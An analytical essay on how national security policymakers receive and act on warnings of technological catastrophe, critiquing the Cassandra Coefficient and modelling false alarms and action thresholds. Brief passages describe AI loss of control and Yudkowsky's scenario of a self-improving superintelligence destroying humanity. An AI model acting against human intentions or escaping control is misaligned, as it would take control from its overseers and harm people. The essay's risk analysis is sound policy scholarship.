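# How National Security Policymakers Receive Early Warnings of Technological Catastrophe

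## What a warning is and how it reaches a decision

Governments that suffer a disaster have often been warned of it. Early in the Second World War, the deputy to Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, head of German military intelligence, was telling the Dutch military attaché in Berlin about Hitler's plans to attack in the west. His warnings were valid when he gave them, but Hitler kept postponing the attack, sometimes at the last minute, and each postponement made the next warning harder to believe. When the final warning came, neither the Dutch nor the French alerted their forces, and the Germans attacked on 10 May 1940. Cynthia Grabo, who had worked for thirty years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, describes the case in her short 1987 monograph, *Warning Intelligence*. She uses it to show how valid warnings can wear out the people who receive them.

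A warning is a message meant to persuade someone with the power to act that harm is coming and that they should do something about it. The sender, or warner, may be a person or an organization, inside or outside government. Scientists and engineers who foresee a catastrophe from a new technology are in much the same position as the attaché. They think they know something, but the power to act on it lies with national security officials. Most of the writing on how such warnings are received and acted on comes from military intelligence, a field that took shape after the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, and it applies only partly to technology.

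### Warnings, forecasts, indicators and threat assessments

A forecast is a statement of how likely an event is, and it need not include a call to act. A forecaster who puts the chance of war at one in ten has done the job if the number is sound, whereas a warner must get someone with authority to take the message in. According to Grabo, that official must recognise the message as a warning and trust the people who bring it enough to act.

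Warnings and forecasts also differ in which events deserve attention. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, observes that most intelligence analysts look for the most likely outcome, while warning analysts ask what else is possible. Grabo judges that if analysts had estimated in early December 1941 that Japan had even a 10 per cent chance of attacking Pearl Harbor, commanders would probably have dispersed the fleet. Read as a forecast, the same estimate means that Japan will most likely not attack. Grabo thinks analysts should report an improbable danger when its consequences would be grave enough, but should not always report the worst case, because they would soon lose all credibility.

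An indicator is an observable event that must happen, or very probably will, before the harm does. American analysts began compiling lists of indicators in the late 1940s, mainly in response to the Soviet blockade of Berlin. The lists included mobilisation, the movement of units from their home stations, the requisitioning of transport for the army and sudden censorship. A listed event that occurs is called an indication, which Grabo treats as a symptom and never a certainty. According to the literature Proctor reviews, good indicators are timely, observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique to the danger in question. Uniqueness is hard to achieve because an army on exercise does many of the same things as one preparing to invade.

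A threat assessment describes a danger, traditionally by what an adversary can do and what it intends, and often by how soon the harm might come and how severe it would be. It may sit in a file for years as background. Proctor complains that many reports their writers consider warnings are really assessments with a cautionary paragraph at the end. That paragraph mostly protects the writers from later blame, and the official never learns that anyone was trying to warn him.

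Writers on intelligence disagree about when a warning has succeeded. Proctor analysed the literature, interviewed 11 American intelligence officers and drew on a workshop of about 25 more. Older writers tend to count a warning as successful only if the recipient acts. The serving officers overwhelmingly required only that he make a decision, even a decision to do nothing, because Western intelligence services by custom do not recommend policy. This standard is convenient for the services, but it has some merit, since an official who weighs a warning and rejects it for good reasons has done his job. Its weakness is that a service can count itself successful after persuading nobody. Henry Kissinger, the former US national security adviser, is said to have objected, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me."

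### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning concerns a broad danger well ahead, without specifying its time, place or method. Tactical warning concerns a specific event that is near, with enough detail to stop it or at least prepare for it. Definitions vary considerably. For Grabo, tactical warning begins once enemy forces are already moving or can no longer be recalled, and strategic warning is anything early enough for countermeasures. In the 2017 handbook of the Defense Warning Network, the Pentagon's warning organisation, strategic warning comes months to years before the event, operational warning days to weeks before, and tactical warning hours or less before.

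Without an early, strategic warning, intelligence collectors have not been told what to look for, and staff may misread or dismiss the last-minute sign when it arrives. The Americans at Pearl Harbor had reconnaissance forces that could have searched for the Japanese fleet, and Grabo believes that using them fully would have averted the disaster.

Proctor would retire both terms. He argues that nobody has agreed on the boundary between them, and that offices use it to claim attractive problems or disown awkward ones. If strategic warning means six months to two years, for example, no office is responsible for a danger five years off. Fixed periods also suit some dangers badly, since warning about an emerging technology may call for decisions on research, investment and budgets years in advance. This is a good argument against putting time periods in the definitions, but a less persuasive one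 against distinguishing a broad danger from a specific one. Jack Davis of the CIA used the terms to make that distinction, and it is useful for technology because early warnings about it are nearly always broad.

Early warnings are also ambiguous, whatever terms are used. While there is still ample time to act, an official can reasonably doubt the signs, and by the time they are clear, most of the useful responses are no longer possible. Some planners respond by waiting for a warning that leaves no room for doubt. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) argues from Pearl Harbor and the Arab attack on Israel in October 1973 that the category of "unambiguous" warning gives policymakers a false sense of security.

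### Who receives a warning

The relevant recipients are heads of government, their national security staffs, defence and intelligence agencies, and the legislative committees that oversee those agencies. Their powers differ. A president can put forces on alert within the hour. A defence ministry can move money and people between programmes, though slowly. A committee can hold hearings, draft laws and influence budgets, but it cannot order a laboratory to close or a fleet to deploy. A warning can therefore reach an important person without reaching anyone who has the power to act on it.

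Proctor therefore advises warners to approach the person or office with authority over the response, or an adviser whom that person trusts, because bad news is harder to dismiss when it comes from the inner circle. Intelligence officers have a briefing system for this, but someone outside government has to find their own way to reach these people and may not find any office that considers the problem its responsibility. This difficulty also arises within the intelligence services, even with familiar subjects. When a danger arises from China's dealings in Africa, the China analysts may leave it to the Africa analysts, who think of it as a China problem.

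### The steps from notice to action

An older CIA study, which Proctor summarises, describes a "fragile chain of warning" that can break at any link. The chain has seven links: someone notices the danger, and officials then have to understand the warning, believe it, rank it against their other business, turn it into options, decide on one, and carry it out.

The people who notice the first signs of danger are often far from power. The first sign may be an anomaly that only a specialist in an obscure subject would recognise, and in a crisis so much raw information arrives that analysts lose some of it or set it aside unread. Warnings are also misunderstood for more ordinary reasons, such as their wording. Studies that Grabo cites found that "possibly", "probably" and "it is likely" convey quite different odds to different people, even among colleagues who have long discussed the same evidence.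 Attempts to assign numbers to these words, such as 60 to 90 per cent for "probable", met considerable resistance.

The warnings of 1940 failed because the Dutch and the French did not believe them. Both understood what a German attack would mean, but they had heard such warnings too many times. An official may also believe a warning and still do nothing, because there are always more dangers than people to deal with them. Officials can rank dangers by multiplying the probability of each by the harm it would do, but in practice they tend to deal with the crisis of the day first. Proctor lists this "tyranny of the now" among the conditions that nobody can abolish.

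Even when a warning gets an official's attention, the official needs options to choose between, and the warner may not have brought any. The available options may also be dangerous. Mobilising an army can deter an attack, but it can also provoke one that the enemy had not yet decided on, and it is expensive and alarms the public. Grabo, who sympathises with the analysts, concedes that a policymaker may have compelling reasons for more restraint than analysts would like. Once a decision is made, carrying it out requires money, orders and staff. If it also requires a capability that does not yet exist, or an agreement among several governments, it can take too long to avert the danger.

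The warning-response gap is the distance between an official receiving a warning and anyone acting on it. When a government is said to have "ignored" a warning, this usually means only that no action followed, which can result from failure at any of the steps. The remedy depends on which step failed. More evidence may help with an official who does not believe the warning, but it will do little for one who already believes it and has no workable option, or for one whose orders are stuck in a budget office. The steps also seldom occur once and in order. Intelligence services usually send a series of reports rather than one decisive warning, and each report has to pass through the same offices.

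### The four outcomes, and the one that people remember

A warning may be true or false, and officials may heed it or not. The four combinations leave very different traces.

| | Officials act | Officials do not act |
|---|---|---|
| **True warning** | The harm shrinks or never happens, and the warning may look mistaken | The harm comes, and investigators find the warning in the files |
| **False warning** | The state bears the cost of acting, and no harm comes | No harm comes, and the warning is soon forgotten |

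People remember the true warning that officials ignored because, of the four cases, only that one reliably leaves both a disaster and a written record of the warning. Successful warnings are hard to see because, as Grabo puts it, "A non-event attracts no attention", and a service can rarely prove that its forecast prevented anything. An official who acts on a warning and then sees no disaster cannot easily tell whether he prevented it or whether it was never going to happen.

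Scholarship on warning has inherited this bias. Proctor's (2025) review of the book *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* traces the tradition of case studies to a 1962 history of the warnings before Pearl Harbor, and most of the later literature also concerns surprise attacks. Readers of these cases will encounter many people who gave correct warnings and were not believed, and may conclude that officials should simply listen more. Supporting that conclusion would require a count of the false warnings that officials were right to disregard, which hardly anyone keeps.

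Real cases do not always fit the table. Hitler had meant to attack on the earlier dates but changed his mind, so the Dutch and French mistook correct warnings for false ones. Heeding a warning also sometimes makes no difference. Grabo doubts that any amount of warning could have changed the outcome of the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

### How a new technology differs from an enemy attack

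An army that is going to invade has to assemble, move and supply itself, and earlier invasions show analysts what this looks like. Analysts cannot list the usual precursors of a kind of technological disaster that has never happened. Grabo also notes that staff may set aside new kinds of evidence if there is no accepted method for interpreting them and no analyst whose job it is to try.

A technological catastrophe also has no planned date, unlike an invasion, which has one even if it slips. Proctor suggests that the most anyone can say about some dangers is that conditions are ripe, as with a pandemic, which may be very probable over a long period without having a particular starting point. Officials reasonably ask when the harm will come, because they budget by the year, but an honest warner often cannot tell them.

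Many technological dangers have no hostile actor. Military intelligence usually defines a threat as capability combined with intent. Proctor finds this formula inadequate for natural hazards and for complex systems, which can behave in ways that nobody in them intended. A laboratory accident is similar. Security agencies are used to asking who the enemy is and what he wants, but in these cases the source of the danger may be a respectable domestic company or a university.

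Finally, few officials can check the evidence themselves. A minister can see roughly what a photograph of tanks near a border means, with some help from a photo analyst. He can make much less of a laboratory result or a measurement of what a computer program can do. He has to rely on specialists, and some of the best informed may work for the people building the technology. This is a difference of degree, since military intelligence also includes plenty of technical evidence, but it makes trust in the warner matter more.

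Warnings about advanced AI concern two main dangers, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that people use an AI system to do harm, for example with biological or cyber weapons. Because someone intends the harm, a security agency can treat misuse much as it treats terrorism or an attack by a foreign state. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop or reverse. This can happen without any person or government wanting it, so an analyst who looks only for a human adversary's intent could miss it.

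## Telling a right warner from a wrong one

Officials receive more warnings than they can investigate, and most of the warnings are wrong. Officials who also cannot check the technical evidence tend to judge the person who brings it. The Cassandra coefficient, named after the prophet in Greek myth, is one attempt to turn that habit into a method.

In Greek myth, Apollo gave the Trojan princess Cassandra the power to foresee disasters and cursed her so that nobody would believe her. The Trojans ridiculed her when she predicted the fall of their city, and she fell victim to the disaster she had foretold. A Cassandra, properly speaking, is a warner who is right and is not believed, although people now often use the name for someone who worries too much. Nobody can be certain that a warner is a Cassandra until events prove the warning right, and by then it is too late to use it.

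*Warnings* (2017), by Richard A. Clarke and R. P. Eddy, sets out a way to recognize correct warners before a disaster happens. Both men worked on the White House National Security Council, and Clarke had warned about al-Qaeda before September 2001. They had noticed that official inquiries after a disaster often found an expert who had predicted it and whom officials had ignored or given only a token response. They call this a "Cassandra Event" and describe seven of them: Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident, a West Virginia mine disaster, the rise of the Islamic State (ISIS), Bernard Madoff's investment fraud and the financial crisis of 2008. They admit that there are always many predictions of doom and that people ignore most of them with good reason. But they think the seven cases have enough in common to yield a checklist, which they apply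 to seven predictions still open in 2017, concerning AI, pandemics, sea-level rise, nuclear winter, asteroid impacts, gene editing and the "Internet of Things" (everyday devices connected to the internet).

### The Cassandra Coefficient

The checklist has 24 traits in four groups. Clarke and Eddy call the result the Cassandra Coefficient. The quoted labels in the table are theirs.

| Part | Traits that raise the score |
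|---|---|
| **The predicted event** | Some response is available; nothing like it has happened before ("initial occurrence syndrome"); experts wrongly agree that the risk is low ("erroneous consensus"); its size overwhelms people; it sounds like science fiction; it is too obvious for anyone to notice |
| **The decision makers** | Nobody clearly owns the problem; they are attached to existing plans ("agenda inertia"); they cannot follow the evidence ("complexity mismatch"); the remedy offends their ideology; they are afraid of looking foolish; they settle for a partial response ("satisficing"); they cannot pick out the unusual warning |
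| **The warner** | Is a proven technical expert; argues from data; questions what others accept; thinks along unusual lines; feels personally responsible; is anxious; has an off-putting personality |
| **The critics** | Hold back because the data are incomplete ("scientific reticence"); have money or careers at stake; lack expertise; say that now is not the time |

A user of Clarke and Eddy's checklist rates each of its four parts high, medium, low or absent, according to the reviewer for The Washington Times (2017). No formula turns the traits into a rating, and Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, a review for the US National Defense University, notes that Clarke and Eddy rely openly on an analyst's subjective judgement. A reader's review on Goodreads praises the checklist but complains that the chapters on present-day warners end in grids of ratings with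 little explanation of how Clarke and Eddy reached them.

Clarke considers the warner the most important of the four parts. In a talk for Big Think, he describes a typical Cassandra as an internationally recognised expert who often runs the programme that collects the data and usually has not predicted a disaster before. He also looks closely at the critics. He counts it against the warning if they can show that the data or analysis is wrong, but takes the warning more seriously if they dismiss it out of hand or are paid by a company with an interest in the matter.

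The meaning of a high score is less clear. Clarke and Eddy define it as the likelihood that a person's warning is "likely accurate, but is at risk of being ignored". Accuracy and the risk of being ignored are separate matters, and readers of the book have interpreted the score differently. Freedenberg's review in the book-trade newsletter Shelf Awareness describes only a way to estimate the risk that decision makers will ignore a prediction. That description fits most of the list better. All seven traits of the decision makers concern neglect, as do most traits of the event. A warning of an invasion from space would score high on these traits because such an invasion has never happened, sounds like science fiction and is no department's responsibility. Only a few traits have much to do with whether the warner is right, chiefly expertise, reliance on data and critics who cannot fault the evidence.

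### The method applied to Madoff

Harry Markopolos, a quantitative analyst, went to the US Securities and Exchange Commission six times with evidence that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. He brought formulas, projections and charts. According to *Secrets in Life*, Altucher's notes on a podcast interview with Eddy, one of Markopolos's points was that Madoff claimed to trade $60 billion worth of options when the market did not contain that many. Clarke thinks the warnings failed because Markopolos was talking to lawyers who could not follow the mathematics. Eddy adds that they found him obnoxious.

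Told this way, the Madoff case fits the checklist well. The warner is an expert with data and an abrasive manner, and the officials suffer from complexity mismatch. But the professional investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor got a different result when he went through the traits one by one. He rated the warner high, the decision makers moderate, and both the event and the critics low, and concluded that the method would have led him to give warnings about Madoff "somewhat low priority". Financial fraud had precedents, and experts had not agreed that the fund was sound, since many of them suspected that something was wrong with it.

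He also doubts that complexity was the real obstacle. Without understanding the difficult mathematics, the SEC's staff could have noticed how many experts distrusted Madoff and asked them for a simple way to catch him in a lie. This is useful advice for any official who faces technical evidence. He expects that Clarke and Eddy would dispute some of his ratings, and they may be right. But they derived their method partly from this disaster, and a careful reader who knew how it ended still could not get a high score when applying the method to it.

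### The AI chapter

The warner in the AI chapter is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "friendly AI" and has spent most of his career on the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. Clarke and Eddy set out his case in an article for the technology site GeekWire. He argues that once an AI system can broadly reprogram itself, it may improve very quickly, and by then it will be too late to add safeguards. Such a system could destroy people without hating them, because it may have other uses for the matter they are made of. Nobody can say whether this is five or sixty years away, so waiting to see amounts to doing nothing. Yudkowsky told Clarke and Eddy that everything was at stake and that he expected to fail.

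Clarke and Eddy treat "wait and see" as a case of satisficing, but they only ask whether Yudkowsky is a modern Cassandra. They endorse none of the living warners in their book and leave the decision to the reader. Clarke went further in *Cultivating Cassandras*, published in The Pennsylvania Gazette, where he wrote that society was not acting on advice from experts "who are very likely to be right". He was referring to the present-day cases as a group, including AI.

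They also got some of Yudkowsky's warning wrong. Bayesian Investor thinks their account of his concerns is fairly good, and better than most laymen would give, but points to two errors. They write that nearly every expert in the field expects an "intelligence explosion", the runaway self-improvement that Yudkowsky fears, within seventy years, but fewer than half do. They also say he proposes "checks and balances" to control a superintelligence, an idea that seems to come from politics and makes little sense if the system is as far beyond people as he believes. Complexity mismatch evidently affects sympathetic readers too, since these two experienced security officials had interviewed Yudkowsky and wanted to understand him, yet still misreported part of his warning.

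The matter was still unsettled in 2026. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had restated the case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The reviewer for Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, called its central thesis unproven. The reviewer argued that the thesis depends on how hard it is to give AI systems the right goals, whether a system with the wrong goals could overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

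Yudkowsky's traits are easier to assess, and they give a mixed picture. He matches the description of a Cassandra's temperament: he thinks independently, he is alarmed, he has made the problem his life's work, and Clarke and Eddy call him divisive. He does less well on expertise and data. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* notes that he never attended college. That may not matter much in a field he helped to start, but it does not fit what Clarke means by an internationally recognised expert. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that he and Soares rely on "vague theoretical arguments", parables and analogies where a reader would expect evidence. These three say that their own critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world. On the checklist, that makes them critics with a professional investment,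 so their objection would raise Yudkowsky's score even if it is correct.

Not everyone has ignored him. *The end is nigh*, a sceptical review by Ball (2025), credits him with helping to introduce the founders of Google DeepMind to their first funder, and reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has acknowledged his influence. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, his account of how powerful AI might become was intoxicating as well as alarming. Some influential people believed only the part of his warning about AI's power and went to work on the technology, a response that no trait on the checklist covers.

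### Do the traits separate right from wrong?

Clarke claims in The Pennsylvania Gazette that the attributes Cassandras share should make it possible "to distinguish in advance" between someone likely to be right and a baseless scaremonger. This works only if right warners have certain traits in common, wrong warners mostly lack them, and officials can see the traits while there is still time to act.

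The warners who were right in the seven cases do look rather alike. Eddy told Altucher that "everybody in our book who was right was a proven, technical expert." They are less alike in other respects. Eddy allows that an off-putting personality is common but not universal, and Clarke describes the Japanese seismologist who warned about Fukushima as quiet. The climate scientist James Hansen, one of the living warners, does not fit the remark about never having predicted a disaster before, because he gave a famous warning about global warming in the 1980s. Clarke and Eddy also knew how each story ended when they described the people in it. Knowing that a warner was right makes his stubbornness look principled, when it would have made him look like a crank if he had been wrong.

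A warner can see a danger clearly and still recommend the wrong remedy, so an official has to judge both. In at least one of the cases, the remedy is disputed. Robert Ford, the former US ambassador to Syria, urged the Obama administration in 2012 to arm the non-jihadist rebels of the Free Syrian Army. Clarke and Eddy believe this would have prevented ISIS from taking over the opposition. The reviewer for The Washington Times doubts it, because the Free Syrian Army was less secular and democratic than its supporters hoped.

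The book offers almost nothing on whether wrong warners lack the traits. Clarke and Eddy chose their cases because a disaster had happened and someone had predicted it, which researchers call selection by outcome. Such cases, however many, show only what right warners are like. If failed warners are also earnest, expert, anxious and full of data, the traits can't be used to tell the two groups apart. Clarke and Eddy briefly mention some failures, including the "population bomb", a prediction of growing famine from the 1970s onwards, but Bayesian Investor could not see how their advice would help anyone avoid similar mistakes. He also could not see how to pick out the analyst who predicted the near-collapse of Citigroup in 2008. Thousands of people with similar competence warn that something is wrong with some company, and he ignores most of them because the prescient warnings look too much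 like the mistaken ones.

When there are enough warners, some will be right by luck. A reader who commented on Clarke's article pointed out that he could start a blog for every major city in the world and predict a severe economic downturn in each. A few of the predictions would prove correct, but they wouldn't be evidence of his skill.

It is still unclear whether officials can see the traits in time. Some evidence comes from Joe Weiss, an engineer who has warned for years about cyberattacks on industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations and pipelines. On the trade site Control Global, he compared his own ratings of that danger with those of Dale Peterson, who also works in the field. They rated 17 traits, leaving out those that describe the warner, and agreed on four. Weiss gave the higher rating on twelve, including four that he rated "high" or "very high" and Peterson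 rated "low". Peterson declined to choose on the last one. Both men know the subject well, but Weiss is also the Cassandra of the book's chapter on the Internet of Things, so he had an interest in the result, as would anyone who scored his own warning. One comparison between two people does not establish how reliable the ratings are in general, but it suggests that an official who received such a score would first have to ask who had assigned it.

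Some traits would be difficult for anyone to rate. Bayesian Investor asks where he is supposed to find decent evidence of the anxiety levels of people he has never met. "Erroneous consensus" has a worse problem. Expert agreement that a risk is low is normally a reason to think it is low, and it favours the warner only if the experts are mistaken, which is what the official is trying to find out. Scientific reticence has a similar problem. Clarke and Eddy fault scientists who will not commit themselves until the data are complete, while Garber, summarising the list, applies the trait to a warner who has rushed ahead without complete data. The same gap in the evidence can thus count for or against the warning, depending on whether the official faults the scientists or the warner.

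Clarke gave a simpler test at a talk reported in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*: real Cassandras give their data to other experts and ask them to prove it wrong, and nobody can. Inviting that scrutiny is a good sign of honesty, and it would expose many weak warnings that rest on data. The test works less well for an unprecedented event, where nobody may be able to prove the warner right or wrong. When other scientists objected that James Hansen's forecast of sea-level rise went beyond the scientific method, Hansen replied that an experiment would require him to melt Greenland, which is a fair answer but one that a mistaken warner could also give.

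### How many marked warners would be right

Even on the generous assumption that the traits help and officials can see them, it is easy to overestimate how much an official can learn from them about one particular warner. In an invented example, 10 out of 1,000 warners are right, and 80 per cent of the right ones have the traits, compared with only 20 per cent of the wrong ones.

Of the 10 right warners, 8 have the traits. Of the 990 wrong warners, 198 have them. An official who picks out everyone with the traits therefore has 206 people in front of him, and 8 of them are right:

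8 ÷ (8 + 198) = 8 ÷ 206 ≈ 3.9 per cent

The traits have raised the chance that a given warner is right from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent, so about 96 out of 100 people who look like Cassandras are still wrong. This is because the base rate, the proportion of all warners who are right, is so low. Even the fifth of wrong warners who have the traits greatly outnumber the right ones. Whether a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe justifies action depends on what the action costs.

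The result also depends heavily on how common the traits are among wrong warners.

| Wrong warners who have the traits | Warners an official would pick out | Share of those who are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 58 | 14% |
| 20% | 206 | 4% |
| 50% | 503 | 1.6% |
| 80% | 800 | 1% |

In the last row, the traits don't help distinguish right warners from wrong ones, because both groups have them equally often. Case studies of people who were right can help check the assumption that 80 per cent of right warners have the traits, but not the left-hand column's figures for wrong warners, which nobody has measured.

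### What a fair test would need

Testing whether a warner's traits predict accuracy would require recording warnings as people make them. Each entry would state the harm, the date by which the warner expects it and, ideally, a probability. At least two people would independently rate the warner's traits before anyone knew the outcome. After those dates passed, someone would count how often the traits appeared among the warners who were right and among those who were wrong. Because the warnings were recorded in advance, the count would include failed ones that everyone had since forgotten.

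Catastrophes are rare, so a register of warnings about catastrophes alone would take a long time to show which warners were right. Including smaller disasters, such as mine accidents and company failures, would produce results sooner, though the lessons might not apply to dangers without precedent. Warnings that officials heeded would need separate treatment, since a successful response can make a correct warning look wrong.

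The second half of *Warnings* is the closest Clarke and Eddy have come to such a test, because they published those ratings before anyone knew the outcomes. One of the seven subjects was pandemic disease, with the journalist Laurie Garrett as a warner, and Covid-19 arrived less than three years later. This deserves some credit, but pandemics recur, and an expert who says that another is coming will eventually be right. Several of the other warnings have no date by which anyone could call them wrong, and seven cases would be far too few for a proper test anyway.

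### Whom to investigate

Clarke and Eddy have a good reply to much of this. The score is for deciding whom to investigate, not whom to believe. They write that they want to help people judge which warnings "deserve a closer listen". In a *Harvard Business Review* interview that IBM quotes on its security blog, Clarke said officials should test the warning, submit it to peer review, try to disprove it and, if that fails, keep watching the danger. Watching a danger costs much less than trying to prevent it.

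On this reading, the 4 per cent is acceptable. In the example, the traits cut 1,000 files to 206 and lost only 2 of the 10 right warners. If specialists then examined the 206 and passed 80 per cent of the right ones but only 10 per cent of the wrong ones, about 26 would remain, and roughly one in four of those would be right. That rise from 4 per cent to one in four comes mostly from examining the evidence, and the traits only help specialists decide where to start. The traits that concern neglect are also more useful here, since an hour's investigation is probably worth more on a danger that nobody is studying than on one that already has an agency working on it.

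To do the investigating, Clarke and Eddy propose a small National Warning Office in the Executive Office of the President, with a deliberately vague mandate to look for dangers that no other part of government is dealing with. Bayesian Investor thinks it would be cheap enough to be worth trying but sees little reason to expect it to make much difference. Garber objects, more practically, that Clarke and Eddy do not explain how officials should rank these dangers against Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, which already take up most of their time. Such an office could at least keep the register of warnings needed for a fair test.

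It would also have to resist being won over by the people it investigated, and Clarke's own example suggests this is hard. By his account, Hansen thought the sea might rise by 5 to 9 metres in as little as 50 years. When the audience at MIT asked Clarke in 2017 which danger worried him most, he chose sea-level rise and said it could reach 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075.

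## False alarms and the point at which to act

Even an official who chooses carefully whom to hear will mostly hear false warnings. In the example of the 1,000 warners, those whose traits made them look credible were right only about 4 per cent of the time. Acting on all their warnings would waste most of the effort on dangers that do not exist, but waiting for much better evidence may mean that the few real disasters happen first.

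### Signal and noise

In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave the study of warning two of its basic terms. A signal is evidence of what an enemy is about to do, and noise is all the other evidence, which is misleading or irrelevant. American agencies held many signals of the Japanese attack in 1941, but they also held signs of a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, and nobody at the centre pieced together the evidence. Secrecy made it harder to do so. According to Copple, the Navy kept both its war warning of 27 November and its discovery that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes from Army intelligence in Hawaii.

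Signals that are easy to pick out after an attack look much like noise beforehand, and each usually has an innocent explanation. As the Japanese fleet crossed the Pacific to attack Pearl Harbor, it kept radio silence while stations on land sent false traffic. The US naval intelligence officer in Hawaii assumed that the carriers were still in home waters. On the morning of the attack, radar operators on Oahu reported a large group of aircraft. The duty officer took them for American bombers arriving from the mainland and told the operators to disregard them.

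Wohlstetter concluded that this was normal. In a passage that History News Network quotes, she wrote that "the signal picture for impending attacks is almost sure to be ambiguous", and that people had to accept this. That uncertainty also means frequent false alarms.

Richard Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. He blamed the major ones mainly on the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and less on analysts who miss the relevant data. He did not think reorganising the agencies would cure this. He argued that the usual remedies either demand more time than leaders have or create new problems as they solve old ones.

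One of those remedies, worst-case analysis, creates a new problem. Analysts who read every sign in the most alarming way will miss fewer attacks, but they will also raise more false alarms over exercises and bluffs. Suppose that an office watches 100 suspicious troop movements, of which 5 lead to an attack. With a strict standard of evidence, it might raise 10 alarms and catch 3 of the attacks. With a looser one, it might raise 40 alarms and catch all 5, which means two more attacks caught and 28 more false alarms. Better evidence would reduce both kinds of error, but with the evidence it has, the office can reduce one kind only by making more of the other.

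### The threshold for action

That choice depends on what each error costs. In its simplest form, the rule is that a measure is worth taking when

probability of harm × share of the harm prevented × size of the loss > cost of the measure

Suppose that the credible-looking warner with a 4 per cent chance of being right (3.9 per cent before rounding) predicts a loss of 1,000 units, and that some countermeasure would halve it. The expected saving is

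0.039 × 0.5 × 1,000 ≈ 19 units

When 96 in 100 such warnings are false, a measure that costs 1 unit is still well worth taking, but one that costs 50 units is not, even though the disaster would cost twenty times as much as that measure.

The same rule, rearranged, gives the threshold for action, which is the probability of harm above which a given measure is worth its cost:

threshold = cost ÷ (share prevented × size of the loss)

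The table applies it to four measures, each of which would halve the loss. The last column covers the warnings that passed the specialists' examination in the earlier example, about 24 per cent of which were right.

| Cost of the measure | Threshold for action | Warning with a 4% chance of being right | Warning with a 24% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | Act | Act |
| 10 | 2% | Act | Act |
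| 50 | 10% | Do not act | Act |
| 250 | 50% | Do not act | Do not act |

There is therefore no single probability at which a warning deserves action. An official can think a warning is very probably false and still have good reason to pay for a contingency plan, while refusing to close an industry. People arguing about whether to "believe" a warner often treat the response as all or nothing, when most governments could begin with an inexpensive measure and do more if the evidence of danger grows stronger.

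It usually makes sense to investigate early, because the findings change the probability that a warning is correct. Taking the 50-unit measure against all 206 credible-looking warnings would cost 10,300 units and save only 4,000. If specialists examine the warnings first and the official acts only on the 26 that pass, the measures would cost about 1,300 units and save about 3,200. The examination is worthwhile as long as it costs less than about 9 units a warning, even though the specialists would reject one or two correct warnings.

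The cost of a measure should include any harm it may do, such as provoking an attack. The estimate of its benefit should allow for overlap with other measures. Once a cheap precaution has halved the loss, a second one that halves the remainder saves only about 10 units at 4 per cent, and the official should judge it by that smaller figure.

Timing complicates the rule further, because waiting brings better evidence but leaves less time to respond. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) presents a mathematical model of this choice. An analyst starts with probabilities for the enemy's intentions and capabilities, revises them with each signal, and estimates how soon the crisis might end in an attack. Every type of alert causes a fixed loss, such as missed training, whether or not the attack comes. Every planned response needs a minimum amount of notice,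 and if the alert comes too late, the state bears the losses from failing to respond in time. In each period the analyst either issues the type of alert that best balances these losses or waits, if the next signals are likely to be worth the delay.

When Blum and Paté-Cornell applied the model to Pearl Harbor, they found that the Japanese radio silence provided considerable information. The probabilities of the various attacks were still fairly low, but the consequences were so grave that this kind of reasoning might have helped the commanders. The model assumes that somebody has already planned the responses and that the analyst and the decision maker agree about how bad each outcome would be, but either assumption could be wrong for a new technology.

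### What false alarms cost

The greatest harm from a false alarm usually comes from how people respond to it. Before the 2003 invasion, US intelligence warned that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but Iraq had none. Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School, writing for the intelligence-studies centre KCSI, use the case to show that a false warning can do about as much damage as a missed one. The war killed hundreds of thousands of people. It also dismantled the Iraqi state and destabilised the region, which allowed extremists to gain strength.

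Historians disagree about how far the intelligence caused the Iraq war and how far it justified a war that the Bush administration already wanted. Either way, the decision to invade was at least as much at fault as the warning. An invasion should require a very high probability that the warning is true. UN inspectors were already back in Iraq, and letting them continue would have done little harm by comparison, so it would have been reasonable even if the warning had been less likely to be true than it seemed at the time.

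False alarms may also make people slower to respond to the next warning. Grønning and Stenslie expect officials to lose trust in a service that has been wrong, and the service to become more reluctant to warn. A correct warning can do the same damage if officials heed it and it then looks mistaken.

The best measurements of this "cry-wolf effect" concern tornadoes, because American forecasters issue many warnings and record whether a tornado followed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado), holding other factors constant. A tornado could be expected to kill 12 to 29 per cent more people and injure 14 to 32 per cent more in an area where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. The national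 ratio fell over the same period, which they estimate reduced deaths by 4 to 11 per cent.

They also found that false alarms caused about as many casualties as longer notice prevented. The National Weather Service therefore could not reduce casualties just by issuing warnings more or less readily. Forecasters have since tried a different balance between false alarms and longer notice. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* raises the possibility that the change is saving lives. It also reports that almost 80 per cent of the warnings for Birmingham, Alabama, in 2011 were false, and that the local meteorologist James Spann has "no doubt" that this killed people.

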